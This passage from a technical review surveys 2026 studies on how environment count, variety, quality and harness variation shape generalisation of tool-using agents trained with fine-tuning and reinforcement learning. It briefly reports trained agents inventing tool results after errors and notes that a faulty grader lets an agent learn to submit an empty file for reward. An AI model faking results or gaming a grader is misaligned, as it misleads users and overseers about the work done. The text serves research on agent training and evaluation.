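Szot and colleagues summarise these results in a formula, which they fit separately for each model size:

$$\hat{P} = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A\,S\,D)\big) \times \sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the predicted score, on a scale where 0 is the starting model's performance and 1 is the best performance of any model in the study. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constants $c_0$, $c_A$, $b_0$, $b_T$ and $\nu$ are fitted to the results.

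The factor containing $A$, $S$ and $D$ sets the maximum performance. The factor containing $T$, which can't exceed 1, determines what fraction of that maximum the model reaches. More instructions per app therefore help a lot at first and then hardly at all, while more apps, databases or distractors raise the maximum.

For the 9B model, the constants are $c_0 = -0.25$, $c_A = 0.236$, $b_0 = -0.41$, $b_T = 0.495$ and $\nu = 1.46$. Suppose a developer can afford 32,768 tasks and divides them into 32 apps with 1,024 instructions each, one database per instruction and $D = 2$. Then $A\,S\,D = 64$, and the prediction is

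$$\sigma(-0.25 + 0.236 \times 6) \times \sigma(-0.41 + 0.495 \times 10)^{1.46} = 0.76 \times 0.98 = 0.75.$$

The same number of tasks could instead cover 64 apps with 128 instructions each, four databases per instruction and $D = 4$. The ceiling rises to 0.89, the model reaches 93% of it, and the predicted score is 0.83. Some of that improvement comes from the extra distractors, since the more varied allocation would score 0.81 with $D = 2$ in both cases.

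The formula also reproduces the change from few apps to many. These predictions use the same constants, with one database per instruction and $D = 2$:

| Total tasks | Apps | Instructions per app | Ceiling | Share of ceiling reached | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 64 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 512 | 64 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 512 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

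Szot and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the three quarters of runs that used the least computation, then predicting the results of the rest. The average error was 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula that used only the total number of tasks.

They also trained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on each of the 32,768-task allocations and tested them on three external benchmarks: AppWorld, which sets everyday tasks across nine apps; ASTRA-Bench, which gives the agent a user's personal data to work with; and the multi-turn part of BFCL. Models trained on the more varied allocation scored higher in all nine comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points. But training on the less varied allocation had already raised scores by an average of 11.9 points over the starting models, so most of the benefit came from training on either set.

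Because $A$, $S$ and $D$ appear only as a product, the formula assumes that doubling the number of apps has exactly the same effect as doubling the number of databases per instruction. If that were true, a developer could save a lot of money by making new databases for existing apps. But a good overall fit doesn't establish it, so a developer would need to test it directly before relying on it. The fitted constants also vary widely with model size ($\nu$ is 20 for the smallest model and 0.05 for the largest), so it would be unwise to reuse them for a different model.

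The tests behind the law were also fairly close to training. They used AppWorld and four new apps from the same generator, and in both the agent had the same prompt, Python code format and tool-lookup functions as in training. The law therefore predicts transfer to new tools and data within a familiar interface. Szot and colleagues did find a similar pattern in data from another generator, where training on 32 apps generally gave worse results than 8 or 16 at budgets of up to 512 tasks, but better results than 16 at 1,024.

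### From imitation to reinforcement learning

All 849 models were trained with supervised fine-tuning. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, attempted each task up to four times, and the smaller models learned to imitate its first successful attempt. The environments have graders and would support reinforcement learning, but Szot and colleagues considered it too expensive to run at every setting.

This limits what we can infer from the law about agentic reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, every task supplies a correct example, however hard it is for the model, whereas with GRPO a new environment that the agent always fails adds nothing to its training. The effect of repetition also differs, because reinforcement learning gives the agent many attempts at each task. These could teach it more from a narrow set of tasks or make it overfit to that set sooner.

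The law is still useful for deciding what to compare, but its switch from few apps to many, somewhere between 512 and 4,096 tasks, should not serve as a planning figure for reinforcement learning.

### Adding environments in reinforcement learning

Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVerse*, give the most direct evidence, because they applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B without first training it on demonstrations from those environments. They built 422 environments from published tool descriptions and kept at most ten tasks for each. They compared training on all 422 with training on 100:

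| Test | Untrained | 100 environments | 422 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v3, multi-turn | 28.88 | 35.00 | 37.50 |
| τ²-Bench | 27.87 | 27.33 | 32.37 |

The agent improved only at function calling when trained on 100 environments, but also improved at conversations with simulated customers when trained on 422. This is consistent with a wider range of tools and tasks teaching habits that carry over to less similar tests. However, each environment had at most ten tasks, so the larger set probably also contained many more tasks, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

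The training algorithm also affected the results. Zhou and colleagues used their own version of GRPO, which gives separate credit for each turn of the conversation. With all 422 environments, their version scored 2.25 points higher on BFCL than ordinary GRPO, which scored 35.25. That gain was nearly as large as the 2.5 points from quadrupling the number of environments.

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) went much further, to 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. They took themes for the environments from real tool servers, tool documentation and product specifications. For each theme, one agent collected data from the web and another wrote tools to work with it. They trained on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and tested on four sets of tasks: database work from MCP-Mark, web search and multi-turn function calling from BFCL, and the airline part of τ²-Bench.

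The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. It jumped between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500. Increasing the number nearly fourfold from 500 still raised the score, but more slowly.

The web search score rose from 7% to 47%, about half of the total increase across the four tests. Scores on the other three rose by about 13 points on average. The 7% starting score suggests that the untrained model often failed at something basic, so part of the web search gain may have come from learning to operate a search tool at all.

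The curve's scores at zero environments match those of untrained Qwen3-8B, but Dong and colleagues began training with supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 rollouts from a stronger model. The rise from zero therefore seems to include the effect of imitation as well as reinforcement learning. The increases from 10 environments upwards are better evidence about environment count, but Dong and colleagues don't say in their description of the experiment whether they kept the number of tasks fixed.

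None of the four tests reused a training environment, but some resemble the training tools more than others. MCP-Mark uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, and some training themes came from real servers built to that standard. The airline tests are less similar because the agent must also deal with a customer, but Dong and colleagues report a steady improvement on them too.

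They also used the agent's failures to choose additional training tasks. A language model examined the agent's failed attempts on new tasks, identified the environments where it did poorly, and wrote guidelines for generating more tasks there. Two rounds of this raised a 14-billion-parameter agent's score from 52.4% to 55.8% on BFCL and from 29.5% to 38.1% on the MCP-Mark database tasks. A control with the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen tasks would show how much the targeting contributed.

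Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, tested far fewer environments. They built 85, with 842 tools in seven domains, including travel, finance and office work. They trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on random subsets of 50 and 75 environments and on all 85, each time using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. For all three model sizes, scores on the multi-turn part of BFCL-v3 rose with each increase in the number of environments.

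On this curve, the gain from 50 to 75 environments was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, but the first step added 25 environments and the second added 10. The first gain would be larger even if every environment helped equally, so the difference isn't by itself evidence of the diminishing returns that Xu and colleagues see. The curve also covers only one benchmark, so it doesn't show whether customer-service skills improved at the same rate.

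When Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on their data without supervised fine-tuning, the 8B model's score on multi-turn BFCL rose from 41.25 to 44.35, but its τ²-Bench score fell from 32.33 to 29.08. The 4B model showed the same pattern, with a smaller loss. Training in dozens of environments can therefore improve an agent's scores on function-calling tests while making it worse at talking to customers.

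EnvFactory also argues for environment quality. Its 4B model scored 48.5 on multi-turn BFCL, ahead of 45.0 for a rival trained on 191 environments and 40.75 for one trained on 526. At 8B, however, the rival with 191 environments scored 51.9, ahead of EnvFactory's 49.0. The groups also used different tasks and training methods, so these comparisons show that environment count is a poor predictor of scores across projects, but they don't show which project had better environments.

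### One company in detail

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, instead trained in a single environment. Corecraft, which Surge AI built, simulates the customer-support department of a company that sells computer parts. It has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including orders, warranties, promotions and rules about which parts fit together. A single question may require the agent to combine several of these. Some records are incomplete, and a search returns only ten results without warning that there are more.

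Experts wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, for one pass over 1,000 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. A language model judged each answer, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. In the evaluation on unseen held-in tasks, a task counted as solved only if the answer met every criterion.

| Test | Relation to training | Before (%) | After (%) | Change |
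|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 unseen held-in tasks | Same company and tools | 25.4 | 36.8 | +11.4 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service at another retailer | 68.7 | 76.1 | +7.4 |
| Toolathlon | 32 applications with 604 tools | 18.8 | 25.6 | +6.8 |
| BFCL Parallel | Several function calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 | +4.5 |
| BFCL Simple | Single function calls | 91.5 | 93.5 | +2.0 |

The retail gain is the least surprising, since both settings involve orders, refunds and store policies. Toolathlon is much further from customer support, with tasks such as managing servers and grading coursework. The agent solved 19 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks in all three test runs, up from 10. It also took more turns per task, 33.2, up from 27.9, so greater persistence may explain part of the improvement.

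These results show that training in one environment can improve performance with hundreds of other tools. They also have an advantage over Surge AI's later office study because reinforcement learning here started from the released model, without an added imitation stage.

Mehta and colleagues suggest that realism, expert criteria and varied tasks explain the transfer, but they did not train on any other version of the environment for comparison. They leave it to future work to test this explanation, for example by using synthetic tasks, simpler criteria or fewer records. Their results therefore do not show that one detailed environment is better than many simpler ones.

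Corecraft doesn't contradict the Apple result either. In the SynthAPI experiments, a small number of apps worked best at small budgets, and Corecraft's 1,000 tasks fall between the budgets where 8 apps and 64 apps were clearly best. Corecraft's single company is also below the range Apple tested, which started at eight apps. A direct comparison would spread 1,000 expert-written tasks across ten companies and keep everything else the same.

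### Training on fewer domains

Removing variety from a fixed collection of environments is a more controlled test. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) did this with command-line tasks in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*. Their training recipe, RIVER, uses about 3,500 synthetic environments that remained after they filtered out those with faulty graders or impossible tasks. They sorted these into eight domains by the main skill required and held out about 300 tasks for testing.

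They then applied reinforcement learning to a supervised fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, using environments from eight, six, four or two domains. The two-domain run used only about 800 environments, all in debugging and systems work. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each agent solved.

| Test domain | Starting model | 8 domains | 6 domains | 4 domains | 2 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 43.5 | 54.3 | 58.7 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
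| Systems | 26.2 | 52.4 | 61.9 | 51.2 | 46.4 |
| Build | 34.4 | 42.6 | 45.9 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Data | 29.2 | 56.9 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 47.7 |
| Graph | 28.1 | 68.8 | 65.6 | 68.8 | 53.1 |
| Numerical | 45.5 | 69.7 | 63.6 | 69.7 | 57.6 |
| Security | 21.9 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 40.6 | 46.9 |
| Text | 44.4 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| All tasks | 32.3 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 53.6 | 49.2 |

Training on four domains instead of eight made almost no difference overall. With only two, the agent improved by 16.9 points, compared with 21.5 for all eight. It gained an average of 17.2 points on the six domains it had not trained on, about four-fifths of the gain that training on all eight produced there.

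The differences between individual domains are too noisy to interpret closely. The percentages for text tasks are consistent with a test of only nine tasks, where one more success adds 11 points. Even the overall difference of 4.7 points between eight domains and two is within the widest 95% margin for 300 tasks, which is about 8 points. The loss could also have come from using fewer environments, because the researchers reduced the number of environments and domains together.

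Yao and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing skills from behaviours. A skill is the ability to carry out a particular step, such as running a test suite, and a behaviour is a pattern across steps, such as inspecting files before editing them or abandoning an approach that keeps failing. They suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes behaviours, which are useful in every domain, while the model gets most of its skills from earlier training. In the two-domain run, several such behaviours also changed on test tasks from the other six domains.

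This is plausible, but the test was mild. All eight domains use the same terminal and harness, and the test tasks came from the same synthetic collection as the training tasks. Moving from debugging to data processing changes the subject but not how the agent acts on the computer. In the Apple study, by contrast, each new app had different tools and a different database. The RIVER result supports training on a narrower range of subjects within one interface, but it doesn't show that an agent trained on one interface will succeed with all others.

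The starting model had also seen plenty of variety during supervised fine-tuning, which used 78,000 rollouts covering a wide range of command-line skills. In a separate comparison, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned models on two sets of 13,600 rollouts, one narrow and one diverse. The models performed similarly before reinforcement learning, but the one with diverse fine-tuning did substantially better afterwards. Training may therefore need variety at some stage, but not necessarily during reinforcement learning.

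### Quantity against quality

The Apple and ToolVerse experiments each used one generation process throughout, so quality stayed roughly constant as variety increased. A developer can't use these results to decide what to do when extra environments are worse than existing ones, which is likely when a team generates them quickly.

RIVER offers a partial test of that trade-off. Its 3,500 environments were filtered from TMax, a collection of about 14,400. Yao and colleagues trained four models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the filtered set and compared them with models that the TMax developers had trained on the full collection. On average, gains over the starting models were 106% larger with the filtered set on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

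This is good evidence that discarding most of a collection can help when many of its environments are faulty. But the filtering also removed tasks that a strong model failed twice, so it changed the difficulty as well as the quality. The scores for the full collection came from the TMax developers' report, and Yao and colleagues made some changes to the training setup. Rerunning both sets on the same system would give a cleaner estimate.

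A larger dataset can even make a model worse. NVIDIA's open Nemotron-Agentic dataset has 335,000 rollouts in which a language model made up the tools' responses. When Szot and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on it, the models scored lower than before training in five of eight comparisons. They attribute this to the dataset's short, simple tasks. Their tests also used SynthAPI's prompt and interface, which probably put models trained on NVIDIA's data at a disadvantage.

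Developers' choices don't reveal an agreed number of environments. In Amazon's *Rufus-Air* recipe, the stage with 1,000 synthetic environments also raised the score on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of real tool servers, from 35.0 to 42.8. Some of the recipe's conclusions come from experience rather than controlled comparisons, so its environment count is best read as one team's choice. *Rufus-Air* notes that most open-weight developers leave out post-training details that another team would need.

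For a developer with a few hundred tasks, the Apple results favour using a few environments and checking each one carefully. With several thousand, adding new tools and databases makes more sense than writing more instructions for the old ones, provided the new graders are sound. The RIVER results suggest that adding subjects is less urgent if the agent will always work through one interface, as a terminal agent does, and the starting model already has broad skills.

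Before paying for a full collection, a developer can run a pilot to test whether more environments improve generalisation. The developer trains one agent on all the environments built so far and another on half of them, keeping the total number of tasks and rollouts the same, then compares both on held-out environments with different tools. If the two agents score about the same over several training runs, the next share of the money is probably better spent on checking graders or writing harder tasks.

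## Designing the tools and the harness

Environments can cover many subjects and still look the same to the agent. The 64 apps in the Apple experiments had different tools and databases, for instance, but one prompt, one code format and one set of lookup functions served them all. An agent can memorise anything that stays constant in its interface, because relying on it never costs any reward during training:

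- the names of tools, so that it calls a familiar one without reading the description
- the keys that hold a tool's parameters
- the format of results, so that it looks for the answer in a fixed place
- the order of calls, so that it always fetches one kind of information before another
- hints that the environment supplies at each step, such as a list of valid actions

These habits are harmless while the interface stays the same. But companies rename and retire tools, and users run the same model in different harnesses, so a developer needs to know which habits an agent has learned.

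### Changing one thing at a time

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested these habits separately. They built a small simulated world from a list of places in Beijing and replaced the places' names and phone numbers with random strings, so that the agent had to look everything up. The agent had twelve tools, and the main ones formed a one-way chain: a name gave coordinates, coordinates gave a phone number, and a phone number gave a name. To locate a place from its phone number, the agent had to find the name first and then the coordinates. Tasks took one to six steps.

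One copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for 800 steps and another by GRPO for 280 steps, both on the same 6,050 tasks. In GRPO, 80% of the reward was for a correct answer and 20% for correct format. Both agents were then tested with a changed interface on 880 tasks about places that were not in the training data.

The table gives accuracy in per cent at the end of training. Most changes affected one tool, and Lv and colleagues repeated them on two or three different tools. For those changes, the table shows an average calculated from their appendix.

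| Change at test | Starting model | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Synonym as a tool's name | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Small word added to a tool's name | 29.3 | 76.7 | 90.6 |
| Random identifier as a tool's name | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar name kept, but its function moved to a new tool | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Different discount in a price tool's description | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
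| Different parameter key | 31.8 | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Slightly different result format | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Tool returns a bare error | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Error message names a replacement tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Error message gives a new parameter value | 29.5 | 57.6 | 83.7 |
| Shortcut tool added | 28.7 | 81.0 | 90.2 |
| Dependencies between tools reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
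| Medical names and requests throughout | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| Request reworded | 20.9 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Request padded with irrelevant text | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |

Because some changes make the tasks harder for any model, the better measure is the trained agent's lead over the starting model under the same change $c$:

$$G_c = S^{\text{trained}}_c - S^{\text{start}}_c.$$

Replacing the tools' names with random identifiers lowers the GRPO agent's accuracy by 5.4 points, but its lead grows slightly, from 62.0 points to 63.6. By this measure, none of its gain from reinforcement learning depended on the tools' names. The SFT agent's lead shrinks from 53.0 points to 42.7.

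These results come from one model in a very simple world, and each method appears to have been trained only once. The choice of tasks alone could move any score by about three points. Lv and colleagues also replaced the simulated distance tool with a live driving-distance service, retrained both agents, and found the same patterns.

### Names and descriptions

The smallest changes to names gave the clearest evidence of memorising. When the ticket-price tool `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, the SFT agent's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 66.9%, and its rate of invalid calls rose from about 0.5% to 17%. The GRPO agent's accuracy hardly changed.

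A harder test kept a tool's familiar name but changed its meaning. In one version, according to its new description, the distance tool returned only the fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, while a new tool did the real calculation. Both agents lost accuracy, but the SFT agent called the old tool more often, at an average rate of 17.7% compared with 3.8% for the GRPO agent.

Lv and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning forces the agent to read descriptions by penalising wrong calls. However, the starting model's rate was 3.7%, almost the same as the GRPO agent's. A simpler explanation is that the starting model already read descriptions fairly well, and imitation training weakened this behaviour while reinforcement learning didn't change it.

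They also conclude that robustness declines as training continues, but this depends on how robustness is measured. The GRPO agent's average accuracy on this test rose from 48.2% after 40 steps to 68.7% at the end of training. Its ordinary accuracy grew faster, so the share of that accuracy it kept on the test fell from 89% to 75%. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest share would therefore get a much less accurate agent.

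Changing a number in a description had a similar effect. Some tasks ask for the full price of a ticket, which the agent must calculate from the discounted price that the tool returns. In one published example, the SFT agent correctly stated that the new factor was 0.1, but then gave 94 as the result of dividing 18.8 by 0.1. The correct result of dividing by 0.2, a factor from its training, is 94. The GRPO agent's performance did not drop with the new discounts.

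### Formats, errors and redirections

Neither agent had trouble with a new parameter key or result format, but these were mild tests. The prompt showed the new key, so the agent only had to copy it. Lv and colleagues describe switching results to Markdown tables or raw logs, but the example they print only replaces "location:" with "location is", and an agent that handles this could still fail on a table.

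The tests of failing tools were more demanding. In most of them, a spare tool could do the same job, and the tests varied how much information the failing tool returned. The GRPO agent scored 62.5% when the tool returned nothing, 67.7% when it returned a bare error, and 89.1% when the error named the spare tool. It scored 89.2% with the spare tool present and nothing broken, so naming the spare tool in the error recovered almost the entire loss. The SFT agent scored between 55% and 58% whatever the message. It often treated an error as if the call had succeeded and continued with an invented result.

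Here too, GRPO seems to have preserved an existing ability more than it created a new one. Lv and colleagues scored how quickly each agent stopped repeating a failed call, with 1 meaning that it stopped immediately. When the error named a replacement, the average scores were 0.90 for the starting model, 0.99 for the GRPO agent and 0.21 for the SFT agent.

Following a correction did not guarantee a right answer. When the distance tool demanded a new parameter value, the GRPO agent supplied it immediately but reached only 68.5% accuracy, whereas the same test on the other two tools cost it nothing. (When no spare tool existed, both agents usually made up an answer, a problem that concerns the reward.)

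Tool designers can apply this result directly by writing better error messages, which takes much less work than training a better agent. ALFWorld, by contrast, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action. Xi and colleagues suggest this is one reason skills from other environments transfer poorly to it. If the deployed tools will return bare errors, though, testing with helpful ones will overstate how well the agent handles errors in deployment.

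### Shortcuts and reversed dependencies

Lv and colleagues next added a tool that did the work of two, such as finding a phone number directly from a name. Because the old route still worked, how often the agents chose the new tool is more useful evidence than their accuracy. On average, the starting model chose it 15.2% of the time, the GRPO agent 8.5% and the SFT agent 0.8%. Lv and colleagues present this as a success for reinforcement learning because the GRPO agent sometimes needed fewer calls. But its average number of calls per task fell only from the normal 2.68 to 2.49 at best, and it used the shortcuts about half as often as the starting model. Long and short routes earned the same reward, so the agent had no reason to look for a better route.

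Reversing the chain hurt performance the most. Looking up a name now returned a phone number instead of coordinates, and the other links were also reversed. The tool descriptions explained the new order, but both agents often acted as if the old links still existed. The GRPO agent's lead over the starting model shrank from 62.0 points to 23.4.

The GRPO agent had memorised the order of the chain, which was the same in every training task. The reversal also gave some tools new names, but this probably explains little of the loss. When the medical test renamed all twelve tools and changed the requests to match, but kept the chain intact, the agent lost only 3.5 points.

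The two methods finished close together on the reversed chain, at 43.6% and 39.7%. But the SFT agent had scored only 15.1% at the previous checkpoint, 200 steps earlier, which was worse than the starting model. The GRPO agent stayed between 37% and 45% throughout training, so its result is more dependable.

### The wording of the request

The agent trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO) lost more accuracy than the one trained by imitation (SFT) when the user's request changed. Some requests were reworded, for example as "Spatially, what's the meter gap between" two places. Others were padded by placing the question inside a long, polite message about old notes. The GRPO agent's accuracy fell by 16.6 points on reworded requests and 30.3 on padded ones, while the SFT agent's fell by only 4.0 and 7.0. Padding also halved the starting model's accuracy, so the task was harder. But the GRPO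 agent's lead over the starting model still shrank by 15 points, while the SFT agent's grew.

This result matters more for deployment than most of the favourable ones, because users phrase requests in their own way from the first day. It also fits an earlier finding that Aissi and colleagues (2025) called prompt overfitting. *WEFT* summarises their work as showing that performance degrades when the prompt's formulation differs from the one used in training.

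In this study, reinforcement learning was safer than imitation when tools changed but less safe when requests changed, and neither worked on a reversed chain. The claim that reinforcement learning generalises and imitation does not is therefore too simple.

### BabyAI's list of actions

An agent might also come to depend on hints that the interface gives at every step. Xi and colleagues use this to explain why the 7-billion-parameter model's performance on WebShop collapsed after it was trained on BabyAI, which provides a list of valid actions. They argue that depending on the list also makes the agent worse at long-horizon reasoning.

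The collapse is unlikely to be an accident of one run, because it recurred when training started from different checkpoints. Xi and colleagues also trained the model on TextCraft and then BabyAI, and its WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0 during the BabyAI stage. BabyAI training also hurt WebShop performance when it followed ALFWorld. However, all of these runs included the list, so comparing them can't show whether the list caused the loss.

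In the Stanford student experiment described earlier, agents trained with and without the list improved about equally on BabyAI. The agent with the list learned faster at first, but the other caught up by about step 200.

Hiding the list during testing lowered each trained agent's score by less than five points, but it lowered the starting model's score by 8.5. If training with the list had made an agent depend on it, that agent should have lost more points than the starting model. The students also added a BabyAI-style list to every ALFWorld prompt, but this did not raise either agent's score.

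With only 50 BabyAI test games, differences of a few points could be noise, but neither agent seems to have depended heavily on the list.

This doesn't settle what happened on WebShop, which the students left out. Testing WebShop would require the 7-billion-parameter model, because the smaller model's score there rose after BabyAI training even with the list.

The explanation is therefore possible but has no direct support. If the list is the cause, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained without it should take fewer invalid actions on WebShop and keep most of its original score. If its score also collapses, the cause is more likely something in BabyAI's short, simple tasks.

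### Varying the interface during training

The obvious remedy is to change the interface during training so that the agent gains little from memorising any one version. Lv and colleagues tried this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), making altered rollouts 30% of the data. On the price-tool version of the test that pairs a familiar name with a new function, the ordinary SFT agent lost 50.4% of its normal accuracy, while the agent trained on the mixture lost 4.1%.

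Each kind of variation mainly helped with its own kind of problem. Training only on rewritten names and descriptions reduced the loss when tools were rewritten in that way to 14.9%, but left a 34.2% loss when an error redirected the agent to another tool. Training only on unexpected feedback left a 30.1% loss on the rewritten tools and a 3.2% loss on redirection. The summary figures for redirection don't match the study's appendix, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact figures. The altered training data also included redirections and outdated parameter values, the same kinds of change as in the tests.

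Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning and to the whole harness. They divided a harness into five components and wrote three versions of each:

| Component | Basic version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions | Same rules within a product description | Same rules within a story and role |
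| Tool interface | Original names | Related names, plus decoy tools | Meaningless names, plus decoy tools |
| Results | Raw output | Extra server details around the output | Extra details in XML-style tags |
| History | Everything kept | Older turns summarised, last five kept | Last three kept, summary moved to a file |
| Workflow | Free | Plan first | Plan first, check progress every three steps |

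These versions combine into $3^5 = 243$ harnesses. Bai and colleagues trained on 18 of them, chosen so that each version appears six times and every pair of versions from two different components appears exactly twice. An agent then can't learn, for example, that meaningless tool names always come with a planning rule. This balance requires a multiple of nine harnesses, because any two components have $3 \times 3 = 9$ pairs of versions and each pair must appear equally often. A standard lower bound also requires at least $1 + 5 \times (3-1) = 11$ harnesses, so 18 is the smallest possible number.

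Each task appeared in two similar harnesses over successive training steps. All eight rollouts in a GRPO group used the same harness, which kept the comparison within the group fair.

They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters for 300 steps on a collection of 13,500 office-style tasks. They used both GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that estimates advantages with a second trained model instead of comparing a group of rollouts. For comparison, they trained other copies in the basic harness alone. They tested the models on new tasks from three benchmarks, in 18 combinations of the components not used in training and in Claude Code, a commercial harness from Anthropic. The scores below are averages over the three benchmarks.

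| Model and algorithm | Test harness | Starting model | Trained in one harness | Trained in 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | Unseen combinations | 19.3 | 31.1 | 40.9 |
| 4B, GRPO | Claude Code | 24.5 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| 4B, PPO | Unseen combinations | 19.3 | 35.1 | 38.7 |
| 4B, PPO | Claude Code | 24.5 | 32.7 | 35.2 |
| 30B, GRPO | Unseen combinations | 30.8 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| 30B, GRPO | Claude Code | 32.0 | 35.4 | 41.2 |
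| 30B, PPO | Unseen combinations | 30.8 | 36.3 | 41.1 |
| 30B, PPO | Claude Code | 32.0 | 36.4 | 42.6 |

Training in 18 harnesses gave the higher score in all eight comparisons. It also helped in OpenClaw, another external harness, where the two GRPO models scored 4.1 and 4.5 points higher than they did after training in one harness.

Training in varied harnesses barely lowered performance in the basic one. On ClawGym-Bench, one of the three benchmarks, the 30B model scored 59.8 in the basic harness after training only there, and 59.6 after training in 18 harnesses. In the unseen combinations, the agent trained only in the basic harness fell to 48.1, while the one trained in 18 fell only to 58.6. Testing in the basic harness alone would not have revealed this difference.

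The unseen combinations are a limited test because the agent had already met every version of every component, though never in those complete combinations. Claude Code is better evidence of transfer to a different harness, and there the benefit of training in 18 harnesses depends on which single harness it is compared with. Bai and colleagues trained the 4B model in three other single harnesses, and one of them produced a Claude Code score of 36.1, only 1.1 points below the result with 18. That harness used related tool names with decoys, extra server details, the shortest history and regular progress checks. A single demanding harness may therefore provide much of the benefit, although training in 18 still scored 5.1 points higher on the unseen combinations.

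Training in all 243 harnesses worked less well than training in the chosen 18 with the same budget, even though the 243 included the test harnesses. Going from one harness to three, which together contained every version of every component, gave about three-quarters of the total improvement on ClawGym-Bench and on PinchBench in Claude Code, but only a third on PinchBench's unseen combinations. Eighteen harnesses chosen at random did about as well as those three. A team with little time can reasonably start with three such harnesses.

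Bai and colleagues did not vary one component at a time, so their results can't show which kind of variation matters most. They also appear to have run each training setup only once.

*WEFT* supports the same idea with a larger model. It kept the tasks fixed and generated training rollouts in one harness (ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls), two (adding OpenClaw) or three (adding Hermes). It then tested the trained 35-billion-parameter models in each benchmark's own harness.

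| Benchmark | ReAct only | ReAct and OpenClaw | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified | 32.4 | 39.5 | 46.0 |
| AutomationBench | 13.7 | 22.0 | 26.5 |
| Claw-Eval | 61.3 | 63.6 | 64.0 |

*WEFT* also varied how the agent learned about its task, while keeping the tools the same. The agent either received the full brief at the start or had a simulated user reveal one request at a time. Training only on gradually revealed requests gave lower scores than training only on full briefs on all three benchmarks, but training on a mixture of both beat full briefs alone by an average of 3.2 points.

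These results seem to come from imitation learning, since *WEFT* describes reinforcement learning only for its smaller models. The number of rollouts can vary even when the tasks are fixed, so additional training data may explain part of the gains. On Claw-Eval, the best mixture scored 64.0, slightly below the 65.4 of Qwen's own released model of the same size. The table therefore compares training mixtures and doesn't show that *WEFT* improves on the released model.

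### Testing an interface before trusting a score

A developer can adapt these experiments into a routine check. The developer first runs the starting model and the trained agent on the same held-in tasks with the original interface and records the agent's lead. The developer then makes one change to the interface, runs both models again, and restores the original before making the next change. If the lead clearly falls, the agent learned to rely on the feature that the developer changed.

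| Change | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Give tools random names and keep their descriptions | Calls to names that no longer exist |
| Keep a familiar name but move its function to a new tool | Calls to the old tool |
| Return results as a table or plain text | Wrong values copied from correct results |
| Make one tool fail while a spare is available, with a bare error and then a helpful one | Repeated calls and invented results |
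| Add a tool that replaces two steps | Number of calls, since accuracy may not change |
| Reverse the order in which tools depend on one another | Missing steps and calls in the old order |
| Reword requests, then pad them with irrelevant text | Actions that ignore part of the request |
| Remove any list of valid actions or similar hint | Invalid actions |

Changes can also interact, so the last test should use a complete harness that the agent has never seen. The developer can skip tests for changes that will never happen in deployment. For example, an internal tool with a fixed name doesn't need the first test, but almost every agent needs the test with reworded requests.

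A sensible start for training is three versions each of the system prompt, tool names and descriptions, result format, history and workflow, combined so that no two versions always occur together. It also makes sense to add varied request wording, failing tools and different dependency orders, which the harness experiments left out. The benefit of varying dependency orders is inferred only from the damage done by reversing them, since neither Lv and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues tried it as a remedy.

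Developers should keep at least one version of every component out of training, so that the final test includes versions the agent has never used.

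## Designing the reward and the grader

Varying the harness doesn't fix a faulty grader. If an agent can get the reward by submitting an empty file, it will learn to submit one in all 18 harnesses.

A false pass rewards an attempt that didn't do the task, and a false failure gives no reward to one that did. Either error makes a benchmark score slightly wrong, but in training the agent learns from the error.

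### False passes and false failures

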